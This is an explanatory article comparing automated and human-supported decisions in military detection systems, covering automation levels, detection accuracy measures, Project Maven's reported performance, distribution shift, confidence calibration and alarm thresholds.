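# Automated decisions and human-supported decisions in real-time military detection systems

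## The two designs and the steps from sensor to action

A real-time military detection system consists of sensors and software that continuously examines their output and reports what it finds while there is still time to respond. Some systems detect objects, such as a vehicle or an incoming missile. Others detect patterns of activity, such as trucks gathering at a depot, or events, such as an explosion or a column of smoke. Armed forces use these systems to guard bases, defend ships and vehicles, and find targets for attack.

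Designers of such a system must decide what happens after the software detects something. In an automated decision, the system acts on a detection without a person approving that particular action. In decision support, the system detects, ranks or recommends, and a person decides whether to act. The triggered action is whatever the detection sets off, such as sounding an alarm, turning a camera or firing a weapon.

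Neither design is new, and neither depends on artificial intelligence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that some classifications count landmines as autonomous weapons. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates computerised decision support to the 1970s. Early systems relied on intricate decision trees. Developers have since moved from writing rules by hand towards training models on large amounts of data. These models can recognise weapons, vehicles and soldiers in live sensor feeds.

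### One flash, two systems

Suppose a camera at the edge of a base records a flash on a hillside two kilometres away, and then smoke. About six seconds later, a microphone picks up the bang. A mortar may have fired at the base, or a quarry may have set off a charge.

In an automatic system, the software scores how likely an event is to be mortar fire, and the siren sounds if the score exceeds a level the designers chose beforehand. People run for shelter before anyone has looked at the picture. An advisory system may use the same camera, software and score, but it shows a short clip to an operator and sounds the siren only if the operator presses a button. If the shell takes twenty seconds to arrive and the operator needs eight to notice the clip, watch it and respond, the people outside lose eight seconds of warning. If the flash came from the quarry, the operator spares them an unnecessary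 run for shelter, which might have led them to ignore the next siren.

The usual way to divide such a sequence comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. At the base, the camera and microphone gather the information, and the software analyses it by labelling the flash and scoring it. A person or a machine then selects a response, such as sounding the siren, sending a patrol or doing nothing. If the response is the siren, a switch closes to sound it. The automatic and advisory systems are identical in the first two stages and differ only at the selection stage.

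Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) describe software that merges many sensor feeds into one shared picture for commanders but recommends nothing. It heavily automates gathering and analysis and leaves the rest to people, although Hepworth and colleagues concede that the picture still influences commanders' decisions. Other decision-support software also recommends actions. Wood and colleagues describe it with the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model of decision-making by the American colonel John Boyd. The software parses raw intelligence and assembles a coherent picture for the observing and orienting steps, then generates and ranks courses of action for the deciding step.

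Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. The operator of the advisory system now judges clips picked out by the software instead of watching a hillside. This work calls for different skills and produces different mistakes.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 experiment, gives some idea of how much it matters which stage is automated. Thirty people ran a simulated control task under several divisions of labour between person and machine, and the automation occasionally failed. Automating the execution of actions improved performance most while the automation worked, but after a failure, people who had been removed from that stage recovered less well. Automating the choice between options lowered workload and improved people's awareness of the situation but raised performance only slightly.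 When person and machine drew up the options jointly, they did worse than either did alone. A simulator study of thirty people cannot settle how a missile crew should work, but it is evidence against assuming that adding a person or a machine to a stage always improves it.

### The ten levels

The scale that most writers use for degrees of automation comes from underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely controlled vehicles that search for and handle objects on the seabed. No machine of the time could do that work alone, so they set out the possibilities between full manual control and full automation in a three-page table. Later writers mostly reproduce a ten-line version from Parasuraman and colleagues, which is applied to the siren below.

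| Level | What the computer does | The siren at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A guard watches the hillside and sounds the siren |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows every response open to the guard |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows two: siren or patrol |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends the siren, and the guard must sound it |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The siren sounds once the guard confirms |
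| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in a limited time | The siren sounds after ten seconds unless the guard cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The siren sounds at once and a notice appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The guard learns the reason only by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and determines whether to inform the person | The guard may or may not receive a notice |
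| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The siren sounds, and the guard has no say |

Three designs that recur in military debate correspond to levels in this table. In an approval design, commonly called "human in the loop", the system acts only after a person approves (level 5). In a veto design, or "human on the loop", the system acts unless a person stops it in time (level 6). In an unsupervised design, no person can stop the action before it happens (level 7 and above). At level 7, the operator still learns what the machine has done and may be able to prevent it from happening again. This is of some use when the machine has sounded a siren, which the guard can switch off, but much less when it has already launched a missile.

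Air traffic control has had a similar debate about whether people should stay in the loop. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, treats this as a question of which level of automation to use rather than a binary choice, and places decision support tools at levels 2 to 5.

The scale has well-known faults. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, argue that the levels do not form a true ranking. If the software filters the list of options and the person has no other way to learn what they are, the software may have more power than the person who chooses, even though listing options seems like the lesser task. The guard who sees only the clips the software selects is in that position.

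They also include details that the short version leaves out. In the fuller description of level 6, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while the ten-line list allows only "a restricted time to veto". The difference matters for a gun crew, because a veto that expires before anyone can read the screen leaves the machine at level 7 in practice. The original table also did not list a stop command among the person's functions at level 6, although the level makes no sense without one. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he and his colleagues expected.

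### Authority for each action

Sheridan and Verplank's table covered decision-making "for a single elemental decisive step", according to its title, which Johnson and colleagues quote. Researchers later applied it to whole systems and teams. The original scope is more useful for a military detection system, because commanders can grant authority for one action and withhold it for another. After the same detection, the software at the base might turn a camera towards the flash without telling anyone, sound the siren unless someone vetoes it within ten seconds, and need an officer's approval before a gun fires at the hillside. Nobody can usefully say whether this system is autonomous without naming the action, and Johnson and colleagues observe that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough.

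Commercial software already separates alerts from other actions. Wood and colleagues report that Palantir, the American data company, claims its MetaConstellation platform automatically sends notifications when sensor data satisfy rules the user has set. They warn that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny, so the claim is better evidence of what Palantir offers than of how well it works. Even when only the alert is automatic, people can use it to decide when to strike. Blanchard and Bruun cite press reports on "Where's Daddy?", an Israeli system that reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert operators when a person already on a target list reaches a given place.

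With the firing of a weapon as the action in question, systems in service spread widely over the scale:

- Active protection systems on armoured vehicles, such as Israel's Trophy, detect an incoming rocket and launch a countermeasure without waiting for the crew, which puts them at about level 7 once the crew has switched them on.
- Close-in naval guns, such as the American Phalanx, can search, track and fire by themselves in automatic mode, at level 6 or 7 depending on whether the crew has a realistic chance to intervene.
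- The Patriot air defence system leaves the engagement of a target to the operator in manual mode and engages it independently in "auto-fire" mode, so it moves between level 5 or below and level 6 or above.
- Aegis, the combat system of many American warships, likewise has settings that run from approval of each engagement to automatic firing.
- Maven Smart System, which American forces use to combine sensor data and find possible targets, belongs among the decision support tools at levels 2 to 5, since people decide on the strike.

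### False alarms, misses and base rates

A detection system can make two basic kinds of error. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of something that is not there, as when a quarry blast sets off the siren. A miss, or false negative, is a failure to report something that is there, as when the software classifies a mortar flash as a quarry blast.

How often each error occurs in practice depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of examined cases that are really what the system is meant to detect. If the software examines 10,000 flashes and plumes of smoke in a year and ten of them come from mortars, the base rate is one in a thousand. The base rate varies with the place and the state of the war, so even with the same settings, a larger share of the software's alarms will be false at a quiet base than at one under daily fire.

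Adding a person protects better against false alarms than against misses. The operator of the advisory system sees a clip of each detection and can reject a false alarm. A miss produces no clip, so it goes unnoticed unless somebody also watches the unfiltered picture. The operator can also add misses by rejecting correct detections.

### Direct and indirect risk

These errors lead to harm differently in the two designs, and Blanchard and Bruun base their comparison on that difference. Most governments use the term "autonomous weapon system" for a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, which is close to the wording of US Directive 3000.09. The risk of such a weapon is direct because if it identifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something prevents the attack. The risk of decision support is indirect. The software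 may make the same false identification, but harm follows only if a person believes it and acts on it.

The remedies differ accordingly. For an autonomous weapon, they are mostly limits that people set in advance on the types of target, the area and the duration of use, along with some way to shut the weapon down. For decision support, much depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output.

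People make decisions in both designs, but at different times. With an autonomous weapon, they set a general rule beforehand, for instance that any object with a certain flight profile counts as a target, and the machine applies it to particular objects. With decision support, a person decides about each object. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons are used only in execution, while decision support can also help draw up the target list and estimate the damage afterwards. A false identification on a target list may therefore pass through several people before anybody fires, which gives them more chances to catch it, though each may assume that somebody else already has.

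Blanchard and Bruun themselves raise a serious objection to this division. A Patriot battery can change from one kind of system to the other with a change of mode. Its configuration, rules of engagement and orders determine which kind it is at a given moment, rather than its hardware alone. Connections between systems also matter, because in some experimental programmes the software feeds directly into fire control and can automatically cue a weapon for the operator.

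A human-supported system can also come to work like an automated one without any change of mode. Under time pressure, operators may start to approve recommendations passively. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to overlook what it failed to report, adds to this risk. Blanchard and Bruun call the worst case a "de facto" autonomous weapon, in which the operator's oversight is only nominal. Their example is Habsora, the Israeli software that reportedly recommends targets in Gaza. A person formally authorises each strike, but the reported emphasis on rapid cycles leaves little time between recommendation and attack. Blanchard and Bruun describe a danger and do not establish that operators approved strikes without thought. The public information on Habsora comes largely from press accounts.

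The objection weakens the distinction between direct and indirect risk but does not eliminate it. The distinction still identifies where in the design a person could intervene. However, an operator who confirms every clip produces the same false alarms as the automatic siren, eight seconds later. Determining whether operators do intervene therefore requires separate evidence, such as how often they reject recommendations and how often they reject incorrect ones.

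## How machines recognise objects, activity patterns and events

An operator who approves or vetoes detections works from the software's output, so the mistakes to watch for depend on how the software produced it. An object such as a truck is visible in a single frame of drone video. An activity pattern, such as a build-up of trucks before an attack, takes hours to show, and the video never shows its purpose. An event such as a mortar shot lasts a fraction of a second, and the sensors may pick it up only as a sound.

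### Objects: from pixels to boxes

A digital image is a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. Most current detectors pass these numbers through a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose settings come from training. Developers supply thousands of images on which people have drawn a box around each vehicle and named its type. A training program compares the network's boxes with the ones people drew, adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many thousands of times.

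For each new image, the network lists candidate objects. Each entry has a label such as "truck", a confidence score between 0 and 1, and four numbers that give the position and size of a box around the object. The network usually puts several boxes on the same truck, so a clean-up step keeps the one with the highest score and deletes the others. The software then drops every box that scores below a threshold. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven shows the remaining detections in yellow boxes on live drone or satellite video, and analysts are still responsible for checking the labels.

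Resolution limits what any detector can recognise. If each pixel covers half a metre of ground, a five-metre truck is ten pixels long, and little in the image distinguishes an army truck from a delivery van.

A system that recognises objects in video also has to follow them from one frame to the next. In an account given to Hendrix for *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, described the first trials in Somalia. Because the algorithm assessed each frame separately, it found an object in one and lost it in the next, and the markings flickered on and off. Analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the algorithm.

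A tracker reduces the flicker by joining boxes into a path. It uses a truck's last few positions to predict where the truck should be in the next frame, then gives the nearest matching box the same identity number. If no box matches, it carries the prediction forward for a while before ending the track. The track includes speed and direction as well as position. Trackers fail when two similar trucks pass close together and swap identities, or when one truck drives under trees and emerges as a "new" vehicle. An operator following a suspect may then be watching somebody else. Manson told Hendrix that spray on the lens of a small unmanned boat could be enough to break the track of a ship at sea.

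### Precision, recall and overlap

Suppose an aerial image contains ten trucks, and a detector draws eight boxes, six on trucks and two on sheds. The two false alarms lower its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, to 6/8, or 75%. The four missed trucks lower its recall, the share of the objects present that it detects, to 6/10, or 60%.

Testers also need a rule for deciding whether a detector's box matches a truck. They divide the area that the detector's box shares with the true box by the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose both boxes are 10 pixels long and 4 wide. If the detector's box is 2 pixels too far along, the two share 32 of 48 pixels, and the ratio is 0.67. If it is 4 pixels too far along, they share 24 of 56, and the ratio is 0.43. Many tests require at least 0.5. Under that rule, the box that is 4 pixels off counts as a false alarm and its truck counts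 as a miss, though an analyst would have found the truck easily. AP50, a common summary score, averages precision across the levels of recall, with 0.5 as the required overlap.

A misplaced bounding box is a more serious error when it is used to aim a weapon than when an analyst is reviewing the image. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, which draws on Manson's book, reports that Maven's targeting software in Ukraine was off by as much as 50 metres.

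A detection system can have high accuracy without finding any targets if targets are rare. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a study of automated content analysis, gives the example of terrorist propaganda, which makes up a very small share of what people post. A program that labelled every item "not extreme" could be right 99.9% of the time without finding any. The same could be true of a program that reported no targets in drone footage of mostly empty desert, but its recall, the share of actual targets it found, would be zero.

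### What the Maven figures measure

Published figures for Project Maven mix these measures, usually without a description of the test. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the algorithm, which the team sent to the Middle East in December 2017, identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) writes that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were incorrect.

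These two statements could both be true even of the same place. If an algorithm finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also draws 100 boxes on rocks and shadows, its recall is 80% and its precision is 80/180, or 44%. A commander who heard only the 80% would not know that more than half of the boxes on the screen are false alarms.

Bloomberg published the best-known comparison of human and machine recognition in 2024. According to a summary on Nordot, a news distribution platform, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. The wording suggests that these figures measure recall, the share of actual tanks identified, but the summary doesn't give a false-alarm rate, the number of images or a time limit. An algorithm that finds 60% of tanks is useful if it rarely raises false alarms, but not if it also marks hundreds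 of barns as tanks.

The human figure of 84% is no more certain. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Human accuracy also varies with how researchers measure it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes three experiments on the same collection of handwritten digits, which put the human error rate at 2.5%, 1.51% and 2.37%. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, researchers long cited a human error rate of 5.1%, but a more careful study later found that only models from 2020 matched the strongest human labeller. The 84% therefore describes the soldiers and images in that test, and an experienced analyst with more time might do much better.

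It is also fair to judge algorithms on images that nobody would otherwise examine. In 2022, an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, according to CSIS. For unexamined images, 60% recall is a gain, provided false alarms do not overwhelm the people who check them. Algorithms also sometimes detect things that people miss. During a raid in Somalia, one marked a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had noticed. This is only one anecdote, but according to Manson it won over some of the project's own sceptics.

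Accounts from 2026 report progress but give no measurements that would allow comparison. CSIS writes that Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it gives neither precision nor recall. From 2023, the Pentagon collected many images of Chinese vessels, and the resulting algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration, but Manson told The Wire China that accuracy remained below what anyone would want. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a published conversation, she said that automatic target recognition had not succeeded aboard the American attack drones under development.

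### When conditions change

The snow result is a case of distribution shift. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) defines this as a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data the model receives after deployment. A network trained mainly on desert footage may learn to rely on the contrast between a dark vehicle and pale sand, a cue that is useless against a forest.

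Maven's accuracy dropped to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green, Manson told The Wire China. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of her book, gives a success rate of 70% for the same kind of model in Afghanistan. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were also useless for judging damage after a strike.

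The Americans fixed much of this by obtaining more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tank column on the road to Kyiv, and having their suppliers retrain the algorithms, sometimes overnight. Scores recovered, but only after the opening days of the invasion, when warning mattered most. New images also need new labels. *Point, click, destroy* says a single algorithm needs about 10,000 accurately labelled images. Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, who worked inconsistently and sometimes wrote expletives on the pictures out of boredom. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of the project, now has a labelling contract worth $700 million.

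Civilian benchmarks show the effect under more controlled conditions. *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) includes results for two earlier detection methods on artificially corrupted images from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better.

| Condition of the images | FSCE (2021) | OA-Mix (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.1 | 42.7 |
| Changed brightness | 38.0 | 38.7 |
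| Fog | 37.1 | 37.3 |
| Frost | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| Motion blur | 21.5 | 21.9 |
| Random sensor noise | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Snow | 5.6 | 5.2 |

Averaged over all the corruptions in the test, both methods kept slightly under half of their score on clean images. Simulated fog lowered their scores only a little and simulated snow lowered them nearly to zero, so the average is a poor guide to performance on any given day. The test also used street scenes taken from a car, which differ greatly from a drone's view of a battlefield, so the table is better evidence for the general warning than for any particular number.

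Detectors show the same weakness on aerial images. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, list lighting, camera angle, resolution, road layout and local vehicle types among the reasons detectors perform worse in new places. They used generative AI to produce labelled artificial images that resembled the new location, and trained the detector on those as well. Across several sets of aerial images, this raised AP50 by 4–23% over ordinary training on images from the original location. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) uses simulated aerial scenes in different kinds of weather, so that researchers can vary the weather and hold the rest constant.

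A shift between training data and operating data can cause more misses than false alarms. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one set of driving images and tested it on another. At the threshold they had selected for use, most of the detector's errors were missed objects. An operator who reviews only detections cannot catch these errors.

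Software can also detect the shift by comparing incoming images with the training data and warning when they diverge. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* points out that evaluations of such monitors usually measure accuracy and neglect how long detection takes. Detection time matters in the study's example of a drone on a search-and-rescue flight, because a warning is of little help after the drone has landed.

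Opponents deliberately make what a detector sees differ from the data it was trained on. Armies have long hidden equipment, built dummies and staged movements to mislead observers, and they use the same methods to mislead software. Tests on images without such deception therefore overstate how well a detector will perform against an opponent, however many images are used. A decoy may fool a person too, but a person can notice that a supposed tank has left no tracks in the mud and question whether it is real.

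### Activity patterns

Activity detection uses the output of object detection. The software collects tracks over hours or months, sometimes together with radio or telephone data, and compares them with a pattern. The simplest pattern is a rule written by a person, such as "alert if more than ten trucks stop within 500 metres of the depot between midnight and four". In 2008 DARPA, the American defence research agency, sought video software that could raise such alerts, for instance when a person entered a building. An operator can read a rule and see exactly why it triggered an alert, but the rule misses similar activity just outside its limits, such as trucks that stop 600 metres from the depot.

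Other systems learn the pattern from data. One approach, which needs no examples of attacks, models an area's ordinary traffic using features such as speed, time of day, number of stops and distance between vehicles, then scores how far new movements depart from it. But unusual traffic is not necessarily hostile, and a wedding, a market day or a broken bridge may produce a very high score. The alternative is to train a model on labelled examples of past attacks and score new activity by its resemblance to them. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation by Shabibi (2026) for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the purposes of Project Maven included pattern-of-life analysis, the study of people's routines.

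Large language models now do some of this work. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that such models can process thousands of detections, identify patterns across time and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. The claim comes without an accuracy figure. Errors in the underlying detections also accumulate, and a model's fluent paragraph about a convoy's purpose would not reveal this. If each of five trucks detected in a convoy has a 75% chance of being a truck, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are trucks is 0.75 to the fifth power, or about 24%.

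The central difficulty is inferring intent, which even perfect tracks do not show. Trucks gather at a depot before an offensive and also before a harvest, and the tracks may be identical. Manson raised a larger version of the problem with Bateman, in which a Chinese military exercise around Taiwan could be cover for an invasion and the United States would find it very hard to tell when one became the other. In such cases the software's report is a claim about someone's intentions, which no sensor measures, and the commander of the exercise may not have decided yet whether to invade.

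Shabibi describes a case from the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat said that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. The software had undisputedly found a vehicle, but the detection could not establish who was in it or what they were doing there, which are the points in dispute. People also misread activity without such software. Kraus notes that Maven played no part in the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul during the 2021 withdrawal.

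Labelled examples of attack preparations are scarce. Anyone with a little training can draw a box around a truck, but to label a gathering as "preparation for an attack", an analyst has to know what happened next, and often nobody finds out. If a patrol disperses the gathering, there is no attack, and the record cannot show whether there would have been one. Attacks are also rare compared with ordinary journeys, they differ from one another, and an enemy who learns which habits give him away will change them.

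Small samples make both training and test results uncertain. If a system flags 9 of the 12 known attacks in its test data, its recall is 75%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%, so the system might miss more than half of future attacks or hardly any.

Afghanistan offered unusually good conditions for training warning models because a long war with frequent attacks supplies examples to learn from. *Raven Sentry*, an account from the US Army War College, describes how intelligence officers there looked to AI-enabled warning models from 2019, when they expected to have fewer analysts and collectors. Insurgent violence exceeded its usual level through 2020. A model meant to warn of a surprise attack after a long peace would have no comparable record to learn from.

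### Events: sound, heat and smoke

Event detectors search for a sudden change. An acoustic system records sound with several microphones at known positions. When a loud noise arrives, the software shifts one recording in time until it matches another, and the size of the shift is the difference in arrival time between the two microphones.

The difference between the times at which a sound reaches two microphones limits where it can have come from. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second in air at 20°C, so if a blast reaches microphone A a tenth of a second before it reaches microphone B, its source is 34.3 metres closer to A than to B. All such points lie on a curve called a hyperbola. A third microphone gives another curve, and the source lies where the curves cross. With some layouts the curves cross twice, and a fourth microphone is needed to determine which crossing is the source.

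For a distant source, the calculation reduces to a direction. If *d* is the distance between two microphones, *c* the speed of sound and *t* the difference in arrival time, the angle *θ* away from straight ahead satisfies

sin *θ* = *c* × *t* / *d*

With microphones 100 metres apart and a delay of 0.1 seconds, sin *θ* is 0.343 and the angle is about 20 degrees. A timing error of a thousandth of a second would shift the bearing by roughly 0.2 degrees, or about 7 metres at a distance of two kilometres. If the microphones were only one metre apart, the same error would shift it by 20 degrees or more. Compact sensors on a vehicle or a soldier's shoulder therefore need far more precise timing than a network spread around a base.

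A system with a camera and microphones can estimate the distance to a shot by multiplying the delay between the flash and the bang by the speed of sound, which varies with temperature. At −10°C, sound travels at about 325 metres per second, so a system that assumed 343 would overestimate a distance of two kilometres by some 110 metres. Wind and echoes from hills or buildings add further errors. If two shots are fired in quick succession, the software may pair the first bang at one microphone with the second at another and calculate a location where nothing happened.

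A supersonic rifle bullet drags a shock wave behind it, which a microphone near its path picks up as a sharp crack before the muzzle blast arrives. The crack comes from a point along the bullet's flight, so a system that treats it as the muzzle blast will point away from the gun. If the system distinguishes the two sounds, it can use the interval between them to estimate the distance to the gun.

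Microphones can locate an explosion accurately without identifying its source. To distinguish a quarry charge from a mortar, the software has to compare the sound's frequencies, rise and decay with recorded examples. Distance makes the two sounds harder to tell apart because air absorbs high frequencies faster than low ones.

Infrared sensors detect the heat of a launch or explosion, but sunlight glinting off a windscreen or a lake can look just as bright. Sunlight is strongest in the visible range and much weaker in the mid-infrared, whereas hot carbon dioxide from burning fuel radiates strongly at wavelengths near 4.3 micrometres. A sensor that measures brightness in two or more bands can therefore use the ratio between them to reject most glints.

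Ordinary fires give off hot carbon dioxide too, so the software also examines how the signal changes over time. An explosion brightens within milliseconds and fades. A rocket motor burns steadily for seconds while it climbs. A grass fire flickers, spreads over minutes and stays near the ground. Errors arise when these patterns overlap, for example when a fuel tank bursts in a burning building, or when low cloud hides the first seconds of a launch and the sensor records only part of the signal.

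Smoke is harder to recognise than a truck, which has a fairly constant shape. Smoke has no fixed outline, lets the background show through and ranges from white to black. Dust, fog and cloud also consist of suspended particles that scatter light, so in a single frame they may have the same colour, texture and blurred edge as smoke. Human labellers disagree about where a plume ends, so the overlap measure used for trucks is an unreliable test for smoke.

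Software can distinguish smoke from dust, fog and cloud more reliably when it tracks movement. Smoke usually rises from one fixed point and widens. Dust often trails a vehicle close to the ground, fog has no source and covers much of the view, and cloud drifts across the sky as a whole. The software therefore needs several seconds of video, which reduces the warning time. It still makes mistakes when a strong wind flattens the smoke, when the source lies behind a ridge, or when a distant plume rises so slowly that it seems to hang like cloud.

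### Why a confidence score may not be a probability

Detectors of objects, activity patterns and events all attach a score to their output. An operator will naturally read "0.84" as an 84% chance that the output is correct, which is right only if the detector is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection in unfamiliar conditions, gives the usual definition of calibration: about 80% of predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct.

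The way a network computes its scores does not ensure this. Suppose a model has to classify a bang as a mortar, a quarry blast or thunder, and its last layer outputs raw values of 4, 2 and 1 respectively. A common formula, softmax, raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each value and divides each result by the total. The mortar gets 0.84, the quarry blast 0.11 and thunder 0.04. Doubling the raw values to 8, 4 and 2 would keep the order the same but raise the mortar's score to 0.98. The overall scale of the raw values therefore affects how confident the model appears, but not which label it ranks first.

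The three scores must also add up to 1. A firework still receives all three scores, and one of them may be high, even though this model has no label for fireworks. According to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), softmax scores satisfy the basic axioms of probability but are not guaranteed to be calibrated. The image classifier in the paper's example gave scores too close to 0 and 1.

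Developers measure the mismatch between scores and accuracy by grouping predictions with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with its share of correct answers. If 100 detections score around 0.9 and only 70 are right, that group is off by 20 percentage points. One remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the raw values by a single number chosen to close the gap on labelled test images. For instance, dividing raw values of 8, 4 and 2 by two lowers the mortar's score from 0.98 to 0.84.

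The correction holds only while conditions resemble those of the test images. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) tested this on models that recognise printed and handwritten digits. After the models were calibrated on two collections of digits, one measure of calibration error was 0.39 on familiar data and 3.14 on a third collection, about eight times as high. Recalibrating for new conditions ordinarily requires correct labels for data from those conditions, and *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that such labels are often unavailable in practice. In the first days of a war, for example, nobody has yet checked which detections were tanks. A change in the base rate is enough to make the scores inaccurate, even if the images look the same.

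Better calibration does not make a detector better at finding objects. In an experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues, which *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* also reviews, recalibration improved the confidence scores on street scenes with artificial fog, but the detector still placed its boxes less accurately because of the fog. Kuzucu's team and Oksuz's team both set their thresholds on images like those used in training and kept them for the changed conditions, where neither method could guarantee how many objects the detector would miss.

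## From a score to an alarm: thresholds, rare events and a second opinion

A score of 0.84 for mortar fire has no effect until someone chooses a threshold, the score above which the system reports a detection or acts on it. In the advisory version of the siren, the threshold determines which clips reach the operator and which events nobody reviews. In either design, the people who set the threshold make part of every decision before the event occurs.

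Outsiders can rarely check that choice. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) studied software that marks possible naval mines in sonar images. They note that the settings of systems in service are not public, but say developers usually set the threshold low and accept many false alarms, because an overlooked mine can sink a ship. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, almost all safety-related workplaces follow this "fail-safe approach".

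### The threshold rule

Signal detection theory, the mathematics of making decisions from noisy measurements, dates from the 1940s and includes a rule for setting the threshold. Attacks tend to score higher than harmless events, but the two ranges of scores overlap, so no threshold separates them completely. The likelihood ratio of a score is its frequency among attacks divided by its frequency among harmless events. If 20% of mortar shots and 2% of harmless events score between 0.8 and 0.9, a score in that range has a likelihood ratio of 10.

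Acting is worthwhile when the expected cost of doing nothing exceeds the expected cost of acting. If *p* is the base rate, the system should act when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives a fuller version that also includes the benefits of correct decisions. The rarer attacks are, the stronger the evidence must be. If one event in a thousand is an attack, harmless events outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, and a likelihood ratio of 10 still leaves odds of about 100 to 1 against an attack. Whether those odds justify a response depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed attack would do.

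A siren and a missile launch therefore need different thresholds, even if the same software triggers both. Suppose a commander considers a mortar shell that lands without warning 1,000 times as bad as a needless run for shelter. The required likelihood ratio is then 999 × 1/1,000, or about 1, so the siren should sound at any score that is at least as common among attacks as among harmless events. A missile fired at a supposed attacker may hit an airliner. If the commander considers that as bad as letting an attacker through, the required ratio is 999, rising to 9,990 if the commander considers it ten times as bad.

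### Ten attacks among ten thousand events

Suppose a network of sensors along a front picks up 10,000 flashes, bangs and plumes of smoke a day, and ten of them are attacks. The software flags 95% of the attacks and 1% of the 9,990 harmless events. It produces 9.5 true alarms and about 100 false ones on an average day, so only 9% of its alarms are real.

Getty, Swets and colleagues point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that this share, the detector's precision, is often low because dangerous conditions are rare, even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold is very strict. On a day with 100 attacks, the same software would produce 95 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about half its alarms would be real. On a day with one attack, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

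Engineers measure how well a detector separates real events from harmless ones with *d′* ("d-prime"), the number of standard deviations between their average scores. If the scores in the example follow two bell curves of equal width, *d′* is about 4.0. Moving this detector's threshold would give the following daily results.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged (of 10) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
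|---|---|---|---|
| Low enough to catch 99% of attacks | 9.9 | 500 | 2% |
| Best for the siren, if a miss costs 1,000 false alarms | 9.8 | 235 | 4% |
| As in the example | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| Best for the missile, if both errors cost the same | 6.0 | 1 | 86% |

Lowering the threshold from the example's setting until the software catches 99% of attacks adds 0.4 true alarms and 400 false alarms a day, or about 1,000 extra false alarms for each extra attack caught. Raising the threshold to a level suited to the missile nearly eliminates false alarms but leaves 40% of attacks unanswered.

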